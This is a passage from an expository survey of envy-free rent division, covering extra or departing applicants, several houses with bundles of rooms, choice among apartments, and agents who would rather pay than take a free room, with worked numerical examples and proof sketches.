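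In the 1,200-dollar house with a double and a single room, suppose that a fourth applicant would pay 300 dollars more for the single than for a place in the double, while the three tenants would pay 100, 250 and 400 more. Since any one of the four may leave, at least three must accept the double and at least two must accept the single, so the single must cost 300 dollars more than a place in the double. A place in the double therefore costs 300 dollars and the single costs 600. If the tenant who would pay 400 more leaves, the fourth applicant takes the single. If anyone else leaves, the tenant who would pay 400 more takes it, and the other two share the double.

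A group can tolerate more departures when its rooms are large. If 110 students apply for two halls with 50 places each, the weights ensure that at least 55 students accept each hall, so any five can drop out. If the same students apply for 100 single rooms, the guarantee covers only one departure.

### Small changes of mind

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call departure-safe divisions "robust". In work on rent, the word usually means that a division can withstand changes in the agents' preferences. Andrew Critch's web tool *Robust Rental Harmony* looks for the rooms and prices that are as far from envy as possible, because housemates' preferences drift over time. He objects to other tools that set prices at the edge of envy, where the smallest change of preference can create envy. *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024) describes work by Peters and colleagues that similarly seeks rents that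 stay envy-free when the agents' values change a little.

Departure-safe prices lie at that edge. In the median example, B must be exactly indifferent between rooms 1 and 2. If he comes to value room 1 at only 199 dollars more than room 2, and C leaves, A and B both want room 2. With n rooms, there are only n + 1 agents but at least 2n pairs of an agent and a room he likes, so there are always at least n − 1 such ties.

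Prices that are far from causing envy may still cause it after someone leaves. If A leaves, the safest price difference for B and C is 300 dollars, the middle of their range from 200 to 400. But if C leaves instead, A and B both want room 2 at a difference of 300 dollars, and their safest difference is 150. The three can start with a difference of 200 dollars and move to the middle of the new range once they know who is leaving.

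## What happens when everyone needs a room in each of several houses?

Some colleagues want to rent a house and an office building. Each building has n rooms and its own rent, and everyone needs one room in each. Nyman, Su and Zerbib (2017) asked in *Fair division with multiple pieces* whether the colleagues can divide the two rents so that everyone gets the pair of rooms they like best.

In general there are k houses with n rooms each. The room prices in each house are non-negative and add up to the rent of that house, which we scale to 1. A bundle is a choice of one room in each house. With two houses, for example, (1, 2) means room 1 in house 1 and room 2 in house 2. Which bundles an agent prefers may depend on the prices in all the houses. Su's assumptions carry over: an agent prefers at least one bundle at any prices, his preferences are closed, and he takes a free room in every house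 that has one.

The problem is easy if each agent values a bundle at the sum of its rooms' values, because his best bundle then consists of his best room in each house. We can apply Su's theorem to each house separately, and everyone gets a preferred bundle. This doesn't work when an agent's preference in one house depends on his room in another, for example when he will accept a dark bedroom only if he gets a bright office.

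### Two agents and two small houses

Two houses each have a room 1 and a room 2. Agent A gains V dollars if his two rooms have the same number, and agent B gains V dollars if his have different numbers. Apart from this, they care only about the rent. No prices suit both of them, however small V is.

Suppose that A and B have all four rooms between them and that neither would rather have a different bundle at the given prices. If one has (1, 1) and the other (2, 2), B has two rooms with the same number and would gain V by changing his room in just one house. He is content only if, in each house, the other room costs at least V more than his. But then A, who has the other rooms, pays at least 2V more than B for a bundle of the same kind, so he would rather have B's. If the bundles are (1, 2) and (2, 1), the same argument applies with A and B exchanged.

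The argument uses only price differences, so moving some of the rent from one house to the other would not help. The agents also satisfy Su's assumptions. If a room is free, the other room in that house costs the house's whole rent, and as long as V is less than that rent, both agents take the free room.

*Two-player envy-free multi-cake division* (Cloutier, Nyman and Su, 2009) gave an earlier example about working hours. Alice and Bob each work half a day on the same two days a week, and together they must cover both days. Their boss splits a fixed sum for each day between the morning and afternoon shifts. Alice strongly wants the same shift on both days and Bob wants one morning and one afternoon, unless a shift pays very little. However the boss splits the money, they never choose opposite shifts on both days. Nyman and colleagues cite this example for rent too, because with two rooms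 per house, a well-paid shift corresponds to a cheap room.

Part of the difficulty is defining envy. When every room in a single house is taken, an agent who envies nobody has one of his preferred rooms. With two houses, an agent may want a bundle that nobody has. If every room costs the same, A can take (1, 1) and B can take (2, 2) without either wanting to trade, even though B would like to change one of his rooms. Cloutier and colleagues therefore compare each bundle with all possible bundles. This stricter standard also makes the outcome efficient at the given prices, since everyone has a bundle they like best.

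The weaker standard would be enough if a landlord rented out the rooms only in fixed packages, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2), because each package would then work like a room in a single house. B would have to accept that nobody can rent the combination he wants.

### More applicants than rooms

Nyman and colleagues proved that extra applicants solve the problem for two houses. If 2n − 1 agents apply for two houses with n rooms each, there are prices at which some n of them can each get a preferred pair of rooms, one in each house, with no room going to two people. Together, these n agents pay both rents.

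The other n − 1 agents get nothing. They make up one in three agents when each house has two rooms, and nine in nineteen when each has ten.

Suppose that each house costs 1,000 dollars, that V is 200 dollars, and that agent C joins A and B. If C has the same taste as A, they can charge 500 dollars for every room and give (1, 1) to A and (2, 2) to C. B gets nothing, although he would gladly pay 1,000 dollars for (1, 2). If C has the same taste as B, A gets nothing. The agents who get rooms envy nobody, but those left out may well envy them, and the group cannot choose who is left out. The prices here only have to work for one suitable group of n agents, whereas in the problem with one extra agent they had to work no matter who left.

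### The proof for two houses

The possible prices now form a product of k simplices, one for each house. With two houses of two rooms each, the product is a square. In general it has dimension k(n − 1), so a cell has k(n − 1) + 1 vertices. With two houses, a cell has 2n − 1 vertices, which is why there are 2n − 1 applicants, one for each vertex.

1. Subdivide the product into small cells and assign the vertices to the agents as in Su's proof.

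2. At each vertex, use the cyclic rule to pick a free room in every house that has one. Then ask the owner for a preferred bundle that contains the picked rooms. This bundle is the label of the vertex.

3. Shift the room numbers in every house down by one, as for a single house, so that each label names only rooms with positive prices.

4. Send each vertex to the corner of the product where the rooms on its new label carry the whole rent of their houses. Extend this map linearly over each cell. It maps every face into itself, so it is onto, and some point goes to the centre, where every room costs 1/n.

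5. Take the cell that contains this point. The centre is a weighted average of the corners to which the cell's vertices go. For every room in every house, the weights of the labels that contain it therefore add up to 1/n. Multiply the weights by n, so that they add up to 1 at every room, and undo the renaming.

The second step needs a bundle that the owner actually prefers and that contains all the picked rooms. Such a bundle always exists, for the same reason that an agent in a single house likes every free room. At suitable nearby prices, each picked room is the only free room in its house, so the owner takes them all. Because preferences are closed, the owner also prefers a bundle containing all these rooms at the original prices.

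The next steps prove what we can call the factorwise dual labelling lemma. Suppose that every vertex is labelled with a bundle, and that the bundle includes a free room from every house that has a free room. Then we can swap free rooms within each house so that some cell has a balanced set of labels, meaning that the labels can be given weights so that, for each room, the weights of the bundles containing it add up to 1. Nyman and colleagues make these swaps in the agents' answers and leave the rest of each bundle alone. This works for the lemma, but when the houses are linked, an agent who has to take a different free bedroom may also want a different office. Asking the agent for the whole bundle at once avoids this problem.

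We now have one bundle from each agent, and each bundle has a weight. For two houses, we can draw each room as a point, with house 1 on the left and house 2 on the right, and each agent as a line between the two rooms he named. The weights of the lines at each room add up to 1, so they form a fractional matching, in which several lines may share a room. We want a whole matching, in which every room has exactly one line.

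We count as we did for agents and rooms in a single house. The lines at any s rooms in house 1 have total weight s, so they lead to at least s rooms in house 2. By Hall's theorem, we can therefore pair off the rooms of the two houses along n of the lines. Each of these lines belongs to a different agent, who takes the rooms at its two ends.

For example, five agents might name these pairs in two houses with three rooms each:

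| Agent | Room in house 1 | Room in house 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Agents A, D and E can fill both houses, and so can B, C and E.

The usual limit argument then gives a single price vector for each house.

Nyman and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a theorem of Tibor Gallai. In a graph with two sides, the number of lines needed to reach every point is no more than the total weight needed to do so fractionally. Here the total weight is n, so some n pairs include all 2n rooms, and so no room can appear twice.

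### Why 2n − 2 applicants are not enough

Aharoni, Berger and colleagues proved in *Fractionally balanced hypergraphs and rainbow KKM theorems* (2020) that 2n − 1 is the best possible for two cakes. In their example, n − 1 people favour the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), …, (n, n), and another n − 1 favour (1, 2), (2, 3), …, (n, 1).

The same pairs give an example for rent. Let m be the lowest price of any room in the two houses, and suppose each agent gains m from a pair he favours and otherwise wants to pay as little as possible. If any room is free, m is zero and everyone takes the cheapest room in each house, so the agents satisfy Su's assumptions.

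Suppose n of these agents fill both houses and each has a preferred pair. If a room were free, nobody would take the other rooms in its house, so no room is free and m is positive. The pairs (1, 1) to (n, n) cost 2 in total, so one of them costs at most 2/n. The same is true of the pairs (1, 2) to (n, 1). Each agent could therefore gain m for at most 2/n. Since the n agents pay 2 in total, they can all do that well only if each has a pair he favours.

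But an allocation cannot mix the two kinds of pair. If one agent has (1, 2), room 2 in house 1 can no longer go with room 2 in house 2, so it must go with room 3 in house 2, and so on round the circle. All n pairs are therefore of the same kind, and only n − 1 agents favour that kind.

### Three houses

The labelling lemma works for any number of houses, but Hall's theorem does not. Consider three houses with two rooms each and these four bundles, each with weight 1/2:

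| Bundle | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | room 1 | room 1 | room 1 |
| (1, 2, 2) | room 1 | room 2 | room 2 |
| (2, 1, 2) | room 2 | room 1 | room 2 |
| (2, 2, 1) | room 2 | room 2 | room 1 |

Every room appears in two bundles, so the weights add up to 1 at each room. But any two of the bundles share a room, so if the agents chose these bundles, only one of them could get what he wants.

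The problem goes beyond the proof. Suppose that every applicant gains V from any of these four bundles and otherwise cares only about the rent, with V less than the rent of one house. Two agents, A and B, with no room in common would together have all six rooms. The opposite of a listed bundle is never on the list, so one of them, say B, would have an unlisted bundle.

B could get a listed bundle by changing his room in any one house, so he is content only if his room is at least V cheaper than A's in every house. But then A could take B's rooms in two of the houses, still have a listed bundle, and save at least 2V. So no prices suit both agents. Enough applicants always let us fill every room when there are two houses, but with three houses, even a thousand applicants with these preferences would not include two who could both get a preferred bundle.

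### How many agents can get rooms?

Some weaker guarantees remain for k houses and k(n − 1) + 1 applicants. The weights from the labelling lemma add up to n, because each of the kn rooms has weight 1 and summing over the rooms counts every bundle k times.

Suppose we pick M bundles, no two of which share a room, and stop when no more fit. They use kM rooms, and every other bundle contains at least one of these rooms. The total weight n is therefore at most kM, so at least n/k agents can get their bundles. Zoltán Füredi proved a better bound in 1981. When every bundle contains exactly one room from each of k houses, we can pick at least n/(k − 1) bundles so that no two share a room.

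For two houses this is n, as before. For three houses it is n/2, and the weights alone cannot guarantee more, except for rounding up. If n is even, we can divide the rooms of each house into pairs and place a copy of the four bundles on each set of three pairs. Each copy can accommodate only one agent.

Nyman and colleagues state the bound n/(k − 1) for cakes, but the labelling lemma gives the same weights for rent. The bound is of little practical use to tenants. With three houses of ten rooms each, it guarantees that 5 of 28 applicants can get their preferred bundles. The other five rooms in each house may stay empty, and nobody pays for them.

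Nyman and colleagues also prove that at most n(1 + ln k) agents are needed to use every room, if rooms may go to more than one agent. The bound follows from an inequality due to László Lovász, which we can derive by a greedy choice.

We pick bundles one at a time, always taking one with as many new rooms as possible. If a bundle adds c new rooms, we give each of them a score of 1/c, so the scores from each pick add up to 1. While any bundle in the balanced set still has j rooms missing, the next pick adds at least j rooms. The scores of the bundle's k rooms therefore add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is at most 1 + ln k. The bundles have total weight n, and those containing any given room have total weight 1, so the scores of all the rooms add up to at most n(1 + ln k). Since each pick contributes 1 to this sum, we pick at most n(1 + ln k) bundles.

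For houses with ten rooms, the guarantees are:

| Houses | Applicants | Agents who can get bundles with no room in common | Agents whose bundles include every room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 28 | at least 5 | at most 20 |
| 4 | 37 | at least 4 | at most 23 |

In the example with four bundles, any three bundles include all six rooms, but three of the rooms are double-booked. This doesn't work for tenants, because each agent chose his bundle assuming he would have the rooms to himself and pay their full prices. If two agents shared a room and split its price, they might both prefer something else.

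Double-booking does less harm in the application that Nyman and colleagues have in mind. An employer divides each of k days into n shifts and wants somebody to work every shift. Shift lengths correspond to rents. The employees have fixed salaries, so they prefer a shift of zero length to any longer one. The employer can cover all the shifts with at most n(1 + ln k) people, and if two of them have the same shift, one can go home early.

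### Cakes with spare pieces

Cloutier and colleagues first studied how to divide several cakes when everyone wants one piece of each. Spare pieces of cake are less of a problem than empty rooms, so we can cut more pieces instead of inviting more people. For two people and two cakes, they proved that one cake can be cut into two pieces and the other into three so that both people get a preferred pair, with one piece left over. For three cakes, cutting each into three pieces may not be enough, but four pieces each are always enough.

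In the example with three pieces each, one person likes three pieces in the same position best, then two in the same position, then three in different positions. The other person ranks these in reverse. Neither accepts very small pieces. Whatever the first person chooses, the second wants at least one of the same pieces.

For larger groups, Nyman and colleagues use a theorem that Hidetoshi Komiya published in 1994, which extends the KKMS theorem from a simplex to any polytope. Each face of the polytope, including the polytope itself, is assigned a point in that face and a closed set. Every face must lie in the union of its own set and the sets of the smaller faces within it. If y is the point assigned to the whole polytope, then there are some faces whose sets have a point in common and whose assigned points have y as a weighted average. The KKMS theorem is the case where the polytope is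 a simplex and the point assigned to each face is its centre.

For k cakes, the polytope is the product of k simplices, and each corner represents a bundle of pieces. For a given person, the set at each corner contains the divisions at which that person likes the corner's bundle, and all other sets are empty. Komiya's theorem, applied with y at the centre, then gives a division at which this person likes every bundle in a balanced set.

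To serve different people, Nyman and colleagues again let them own the vertices of a triangulation. If k(n − 1) + 1 people want a piece from each of k cakes, and each cake has n pieces, at least n/(k − 1) of them can get preferred bundles with no piece in common. If there are only p people, each can own several vertices in a cell. Several of the chosen bundles may then belong to the same person, so the guarantee falls to p/(2k(k − 1)) people, or p/(k(k − 1)) if p divides k(n − 1) + 1.

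A similar result holds for a single cake cut into n pieces, when each of n people wants k of them. At least n/(k² − k + 1) people can get what they want, which is at least a third of them if everyone wants two pieces. The bound is weaker than for separate cakes because any two pieces can belong to the same bundle.

McGinnis's general theorem also covers guests from k(n − 1) + 1 families. If, at every division, at least one member of each family likes a bundle with no empty pieces, then n/(k − 1) guests from different families can get preferred bundles that share no pieces.

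### A topological version of Hall's theorem

Aharoni and colleagues improved several of these bounds. They add the people as one more side of the problem, much as Meunier and Su did for one house. They look for a division and a set of weighted combinations, each made up of a person and a bundle he likes, instead of taking one answer from each person. The total weight is the same for every person, and the same for every piece of a given cake. They then ask how many of these combinations can be chosen so that no two share a person or a piece.

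When everyone wants a single piece, Hall's theorem decides by counting whether they can all get one they like. Counting is not enough for pairs of pieces, because a group may like many pairs that all overlap. Ron Aharoni and Penny Haxell had found a replacement, the topological Hall theorem, which uses a shape built for each group of people. The shape has a point for every pair of pieces that somebody in the group likes, a line joining any two pairs that don't share a piece, a filled triangle for any three pairs no two of which share a piece, and so on. For one person the shape must be non-empty, for two people it must be connected, and for larger groups it must also have no holes up to a dimension that grows with the group. If the shape meets this condition for every group, everyone can get a pair they like, with no piece going to two people.

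The case of two people shows why this works. Suppose that A likes (1, 1) and (2, 2), and that B likes (1, 2) and (2, 1). The shape is two separate lines, one for each person, so the condition fails. Now suppose the second cake is cut into three pieces and B also likes (1, 3). This pair has no piece in common with (2, 2), so a line joins the two, and A can take (2, 2) while B takes (1, 3). In general, if each person likes some pair and the whole shape is connected, then either a line joins one person's pair to the other's, or they both like the same pair and any line from it gives a solution.

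Aharoni and colleagues use a combinatorial game to show that the balanced weights make the shape sufficiently connected. Two players take turns: one offers lines of a graph, and the other either deletes the line or removes its two ends with all their neighbours. The number of removals gives a lower bound on how well connected the shape is. This leads to new guarantees for two cakes:

- If n people share two cakes with n pieces each, at least half of them can get preferred pairs. The earlier bound for this case was a quarter.
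- If each cake has 2n − 1 pieces, all n people can get preferred pairs. For three people, five pieces per cake are therefore enough, as Lebert, Meunier and Carbonneaux had already proved in 2013.
- If n is even and one cake has n pieces, it is enough to cut the other into n² − n/2 pieces. With only 2n − 2 pieces in the second cake, some groups of n people cannot all get preferred pairs. For four people, 14 pieces are enough and 6 are not.

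The old method still gives the stronger result when 2n − 1 people share two cakes with n pieces each. Nyman and colleagues used it to prove that n of them can get preferred pairs, whereas balanced weights alone cannot guarantee more than about 4n/5. Balanced weights allow one person to appear in many combinations, while in the older proof each person names exactly one pair in the cell.

### Choosing one apartment among several

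House-hunters more often find several apartments and need only one. *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* studies n quasilinear agents who must agree on an apartment and then divide its rooms and rent. Each agent gets one room, so there are no bundles. The difficulty is that the agents may disagree about which apartment to take.

Suppose there are two agents and two apartments, each with two identical rooms and a rent of 300 dollars. Agent A values a room in apartment 1 at 200 dollars and a room in apartment 2 at 100. Agent B has the opposite values. The only envy-free rents within each apartment are 150 dollars per room. At these rents, A would be 50 dollars ahead in apartment 1 and 50 dollars behind in apartment 2. The reverse is true for B, so they cannot agree on where to live.

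In the strictest solution, nobody would prefer any room in any apartment to their own. No such solution exists here or in many other cases. If the agents' values are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that one exists does not approach 1 as the number of apartments grows. But if the agents look at new apartments one at a time and can stop whenever they like, then with probability 1 they will eventually reach a point where such a solution exists.

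*Multi-Apartment Rent Division* therefore proposes a weaker standard, negotiated envy-freeness. The agents start with an assignment of rooms and envy-free rents in every apartment, then bargain in pairs. One agent agrees to pay more in one apartment and the same amount less in another, while a second agent does the reverse. This changes neither the total rent of each apartment nor the sum of each agent's rents over all the apartments. The agents may stop when there is an apartment that everyone likes at least as much as any other, given the room and rent they would have in each.

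In the example, A offers to pay 50 dollars more in apartment 1 and 50 less in apartment 2, and B does the reverse:

| | A's rent | B's rent | A's value minus rent | B's value minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Apartment 2 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents are now indifferent between the apartments, so they can take either one.

Such an agreement always exists. The construction starts with envy-free rents in every apartment and records the sum of each agent's rents across the apartments. It then keeps the same rooms but changes the rents so that within each apartment, all agents have the same value minus rent. Everyone then ranks the apartments in the same way. Finally, it raises or lowers each agent's rent by a fixed amount, the same in every apartment, to restore that agent's original sum. These changes cancel out within each apartment, so its total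 rent stays the same. They also don't affect how an agent ranks the apartments, so everyone still agrees that the best one is the apartment with the largest total value minus rent. A polynomial-time algorithm can find an agreement of this kind that is best for the worst-off agent.

The agents may still envy each other in the apartment they choose. If they move into apartment 1, A pays twice as much as B for an identical room. A has accepted this in return for living where he wants, but he would still rather have B's room at B's price.

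## Do the results hold for agents who would rather pay than take a free room?

Suppose a three-room house costs 1,000 dollars, and one tenant values the rooms at 800, 100 and 100 dollars. At prices of 600, 400 and 0 dollars, he would gain 200 dollars from room 1 and 100 dollars from the free room, so he would rather pay for room 1. Segal-Halevi (2022), in *Generalized Rental Harmony*, gives a similar example with four rooms. Su's theorem and its four extensions don't cover this tenant, because they all assume miserly agents.

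In a house with three or more rooms, a quasilinear agent is miserly only if he values all the rooms equally. If he values room 1 more than room 2, we can make room 2 free, charge less than the difference in value for room 1, and put the rest of the rent on the other rooms. He then prefers room 1 to the free room. In a house with two rooms, if one is free, the other costs the whole rent, so an agent violates the miserly assumption only if he values the better room above the other by more than the whole rent. Azrieli and Shmaya's remark that any two different values violate the assumption is therefore not quite true for two rooms.

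Su also gave a weaker assumption that is enough for his theorem: nobody chooses the most expensive room when another room is free. If a room is free, the other n − 1 rooms share the rent R, so the most expensive one costs at least R/(n − 1). A quasilinear agent therefore meets the weaker assumption exactly when his values for any two rooms differ by less than R/(n − 1). In the example this limit is 500 dollars and the tenant's values differ by 700, so he does not meet the assumption. The limit falls as the number of rooms grows, and with ten rooms and the same rent it is about 111 dollars.

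### A boundary where rooms are expensive

The proofs need to know what agents choose on the boundary of the simplex. In the price simplex, some room is free there, which tells us little about a quasilinear agent. Segal-Halevi keeps the simplex but changes the prices that its points stand for. He picks a high price T and gives the point x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the prices

pⱼ = T − (Tn − R)·xⱼ.

The coordinates add up to 1, so the prices add up to nT − (Tn − R) = R. A larger coordinate now means a lower price, and a zero coordinate means the room costs T. Some prices may be negative, in which case the person in that room receives money from the others.

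For the tenant in the example, we can take T = 1,000, so that pⱼ = 1,000 − 2,000·xⱼ:

| Point | Prices | Rooms he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1,000, −1,000, 1,000 | 2 |
| (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 1,000, 0, 0 | 2 and 3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0, 0, 1,000 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 600, 400, 0 | 1 |

The awkward prices of 600, 400 and 0 now correspond to an interior point, where any label is allowed. On the boundary, the agent always prefers a room with a positive coordinate, as Sperner's rule requires.

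Segal-Halevi calls the agents for whom this works compensable ("convincible" in his first preprint, from December 2019). An agent is compensable if there is a positive number T with the following property. At any prices that add up to R, if at least one room costs 0 or less and at least one costs T or more, he has a preferred room that costs less than T. For such an agent, a room can become so expensive that a free room makes up for not getting it.

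If the property holds for some T, it also holds for every larger number, so we can choose one T that works for all the agents and is at least R. At a boundary point, some room costs T. The other rooms cost R − T in total, which is not positive, so at least one of them costs 0 or less. Each agent then has a preferred room that costs less than T, and this room has a positive coordinate. If he always names such a room, his answers form a Sperner labelling. We don't need the cyclic rule for free rooms or any renaming, and the rest of Su's proof works unchanged.

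Azrieli and Shmaya's inverted simplex for cakes and chores lies inside the price simplex, whereas Segal-Halevi's is larger and contains every non-negative price vector.

### Miserly, quasilinear and compensable agents

Quasilinear agents are compensable. Let D be the largest difference between an agent's values for two rooms, and let T be any number larger than D. If he moves from a room that costs T or more to one that costs 0 or less, he loses at most D in value and saves at least T, so he never prefers the more expensive room.

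Su's assumptions don't cover how miserly agents choose at negative prices, so we assume that whenever some price is negative, a miserly agent likes exactly the rooms that cost 0 or less. His preferences remain closed, because a room that costs 0 or less along a convergent sequence of prices also costs 0 or less at the limit. If no price is negative at the limit, the room is free there, so he still likes it. He is compensable with any positive T, because whenever there are rooms that cost 0 or less, he chooses one of them.

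This gives back Su's theorem. If all agents behave this way, nobody takes a room with a positive price while another price is negative. The total rent is positive, so some room has a positive price, and it would stay empty if any price were negative. The envy-free prices must therefore be non-negative, and at such prices the agents' preferences are the original ones. If miserly and quasilinear agents share a house, negative prices may occur, and the result then requires the miserly agents to actually behave this way.

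Some compensable agents are neither miserly nor quasilinear. Suppose the tenant in the example thinks that an expensive room 3 will attract a quiet neighbour for room 2. He adds a tenth of room 3's price to his value for room 2, an amount he keeps between 0 and 100 dollars. His choice between rooms 1 and 2 can depend on the price of room 3, so he is not quasilinear. He still pays for room 1 when the three rooms are priced at 600, 400 and 0 dollars, so he is not miserly. But his values never differ by more than 700 dollars, so he is compensable.

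| | Miserly | Quasilinear | Compensable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a third room's price affect the choice between two rooms? | yes | no | yes |
| Can the agent strictly prefer to pay when a room is free? | no | yes | yes |
| Can a group of such agents need negative prices? | no | yes | yes |

### The four extensions

Segal-Halevi lists all four extensions among the results that carry over to compensable agents. They carry over because the product construction starts from Sperner labellings, then uses only the weights on agents and rooms, and ends with a limit that needs closed preferences. The details differ slightly from case to case.

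**Shared rooms.** If the house has m rooms for n agents, we replace n with m in the price map and leave the weights on agents and rooms unchanged. A quasilinear agent pays only his share of a room's price, so T must exceed D times the largest capacity. In the 1,200-dollar house with a double and a single room, suppose the three tenants would pay 100, 1,500 and 1,800 dollars more for the single than for a place in the double. The last two would choose the single even if it cost the whole rent and the double were free. For only one of them to want the single, it must cost between 1,500 and 1,800 dollars more than a place in the double. The two people in the double then receive between 100 and 200 dollars each, and the person in the single pays between 1,400 and 1,600.

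When one agent is secretive, only the n − 1 known agents have to be compensable. Neither known agent in the 900-dollar house is miserly, so the theorem of Frick and colleagues does not guarantee that the two can find prices for an unknown third agent, but the version for compensable agents does.

**An extra agent.** All n + 1 agents have to be compensable, since any of them may stay. Meunier and Su prove their theorem for cake, then relabel the free rooms to get the version for rent. With Segal-Halevi's prices, the cake proof applies to rent unchanged. Suppose three quasilinear agents want a two-room house for 1,000 dollars and would pay 1,200, 1,300 and 1,500 dollars more for room 1 than for room 2. The difference between the two rents must be the median, 1,300 dollars, so room 1 costs 1,150 and room 2 costs −150. Quasilinear agents have only one departure-safe price vector, so this group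 cannot avoid a negative rent if it wants to fix the rents before someone leaves.

**Several houses.** We use a separate price map for each house, with that house's own rent, and choose T at least as large as every rent. We then assume that, at any prices, the agent has a single preferred bundle in which his room costs less than T in every house that has both a room at 0 or less and a room at T or more. It is not enough for different preferred bundles to do this in different houses.

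An agent who puts a money value on every bundle and subtracts the rents meets this assumption, even if the value he puts on an office depends on which bedroom he has. Let T exceed the largest difference between his values for any two bundles. If his bundle included a room with rent T or more, and another room in the same house had rent 0 or less, he would gain by switching to that other room.

The labels now obey Sperner's rule in every house, the condition Nyman and colleagues use for several cakes. For two houses with n rooms each and 2n − 1 applicants, their lemma for cakes gives n applicants who can all have preferred pairs of rooms. With the new prices, their proof for rent no longer needs to swap free rooms. Extra applicants are still needed, because the two agents, one who wants matching room numbers and one who wants non-matching numbers, are also compensable.

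### An earlier theorem for a secretive agent

In November 2018, about a year before Segal-Halevi's preprint, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved the secretive-agent theorem for a large class of agents who are not miserly. In their model, each known agent's utility for a room depends only on that room's price, and is continuous and strictly decreasing in it. There is also some amount M such that every known agent would rather have any room for free than any room at price M. Lars-Gunnar Svensson in 1983, and later Alkan, Demange and Gale, had shown that envy-free prices exist when all n agents have such utilities.

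The proof sets the price of room r at M(1 − n·xᵣ), which is Segal-Halevi's map with T = M and R = 0. At least one coordinate is 1/n or more, so at least one room costs 0 or less. A room whose coordinate is zero costs M, and nobody prefers it. For each known agent, the sets of points at which he prefers each room therefore satisfy the KKM condition. The theorem of Asada and colleagues about n − 1 such coverings then gives one point that works whichever room the secretive agent chooses.

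Since these prices add up to 0, the theorem by itself does not divide a given rent R. For quasilinear agents, we can add R/n to every price without changing anyone's choice. For other agents, a uniform increase can change which room they prefer. A person might pay extra for a large room when rents are low but not when all rents are high. To handle these agents, we can use Segal-Halevi's map with the actual rent and an M of at least R. The rest of the proof stays the same.

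Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call their theorem incomparable with the earlier ones, because agents can be quasilinear without being miserly, and vice versa. So Asada and colleagues first proved the secretive-agent theorem for miserly rent-payers, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues first proved it for continuous, decreasing and bounded utilities. Segal-Halevi brought both results under one assumption, which allows both quasilinear and miserly agents, and proved the other three extensions under it as well.

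### Paying someone to live in the house

A drawback of this generality is that prices can be negative. Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour had pointed out that quasilinear agents can make negative prices unavoidable. This can happen even if every agent's values add up to exactly the rent. Suppose four people rent a four-room house for 1,000 dollars. Two of them each value room 1 at 1,000 dollars, the other two each value room 2 at 1,000 dollars, and each person values the remaining three rooms at nothing.

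One of the first pair must get room 1, and neither may envy the other, so room 1 must cost exactly 1,000 dollars more than the other's room. The same holds for the second pair and room 2. The remaining two people get rooms 3 and 4, which are worthless to both, so these rooms must have the same price q. The total is 2(q + 1,000) + 2q = 1,000, so q = −250. The people in rooms 1 and 2 each pay 750 dollars, and the other two each receive 250.

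Su notes that his theorem remains true without the miserly assumption if rents can be negative, and asks whether the others might then be better off without the subsidised housemate. In this example they would, because the people in rooms 1 and 2 could rent the house by themselves for 500 dollars each and have two spare rooms.

People who refuse to pay a housemate can compromise. Azrieli and Shmaya observe that any closed preferences under which an agent always likes some room can be made to fit their assumptions by adding every free room to the agent's list. Their theorem then gives non-negative prices at which everybody has either a room they prefer under their original preferences or a free room, so only people who pay nothing can envy anyone. In the example, rooms 1 and 2 could cost 500 dollars each, and the other two people would live for free but still envy the people in those rooms.

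### Cakes that some people do not want

The change of prices works because rents have no limit, so we can raise the price of a room until every agent turns it down. A piece of cake, by contrast, cannot have negative length, so the boundary of the simplex consists of divisions with an empty piece. If some people like cake and others don't, they disagree about whether to take an empty piece.

*Envy-free cake division without assuming the players prefer nonempty pieces* deals with this case. When all n pieces have positive length, every person must like at least one of them. When there are fewer non-empty pieces, a person may prefer to get nothing. For example, a guest who dislikes cake takes the smallest piece out of politeness if there is one for everyone, but otherwise prefers none. A proof like Su's for rent works if all the guests are like him, and the usual theorem applies if they all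 like cake. Mixed groups need a new argument, which Meunier and Zerbib found for four people and for any prime number of people.

They label each vertex of a triangulation with a set of pieces that its owner accepts, and represent the set by the centre of the face whose corners correspond to those pieces. If the determinant formed by a cell's n points is not zero, we can pick a different piece from each of the cell's n sets. To find such a cell, they surround the triangulation with an extra layer and give the outer vertices labels that obey Sperner's rule. The determinants, including those in the layer, then sum to 1 or −1.

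The position of an empty piece in the row does not matter, so the same divisions appear on every facet of the simplex, and the n parts of the layer all contribute the same amount c. If every determinant inside the layer were zero, nc would be 1 or −1. But c is a fraction whose denominator is a product of whole numbers smaller than n, so nc cannot be 1 or −1 when n is prime. For four people, with a suitable choice of labels, the denominator is 6, and four times a whole number of sixths is never 1 or −1. The argument fails for six people because the denominator is 120, and six times 20/120 is 1.

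Segal-Halevi proved the result for up to three people and conjectured it for any number. Avvakumov and Karasev disproved the conjecture with counterexamples starting at six people. Meunier and Zerbib's proof does not extend to a secretive agent. Panina and Živaljević later used a different method for that case.

### What would be a necessary condition?

Segal-Halevi asks whether the theorem for rent can cover still more agents, and what condition is necessary for envy-free prices to exist. Such prices can exist even if not every agent is compensable. For example, if one agent insists on room 1 at any price and the other n − 1 agents are compensable, they can treat him as the secretive agent and let him take room 1. If two agents insist on room 1, no prices are envy-free.

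The result can also fail when preferences are not closed. Suppose two tenants rent a two-room house for 1,000 dollars, and each values room 1 at 500 dollars more than room 2 but cannot pay more than 600 dollars for a room. If room 1 costs 600 dollars or less, both want it. If it costs more, neither can afford it, so both want room 2. No split is therefore envy-free, even though each tenant can always afford at least one of the rooms. These preferences are not closed because each tenant chooses room 2 when room 1 costs even slightly more than 600 dollars, but strictly prefers room 1 at exactly 600.

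Suppose a condition on individual agents guarantees envy-free prices for every group whose members all meet it. The group could be n agents with identical preferences. At envy-free prices each of them gets a different room that he likes, and since their preferences are identical, each likes all n rooms. So for every agent who meets the condition, there must be prices at which he likes all the rooms. With two rooms this is also sufficient, since one agent can set these prices and let the other choose.

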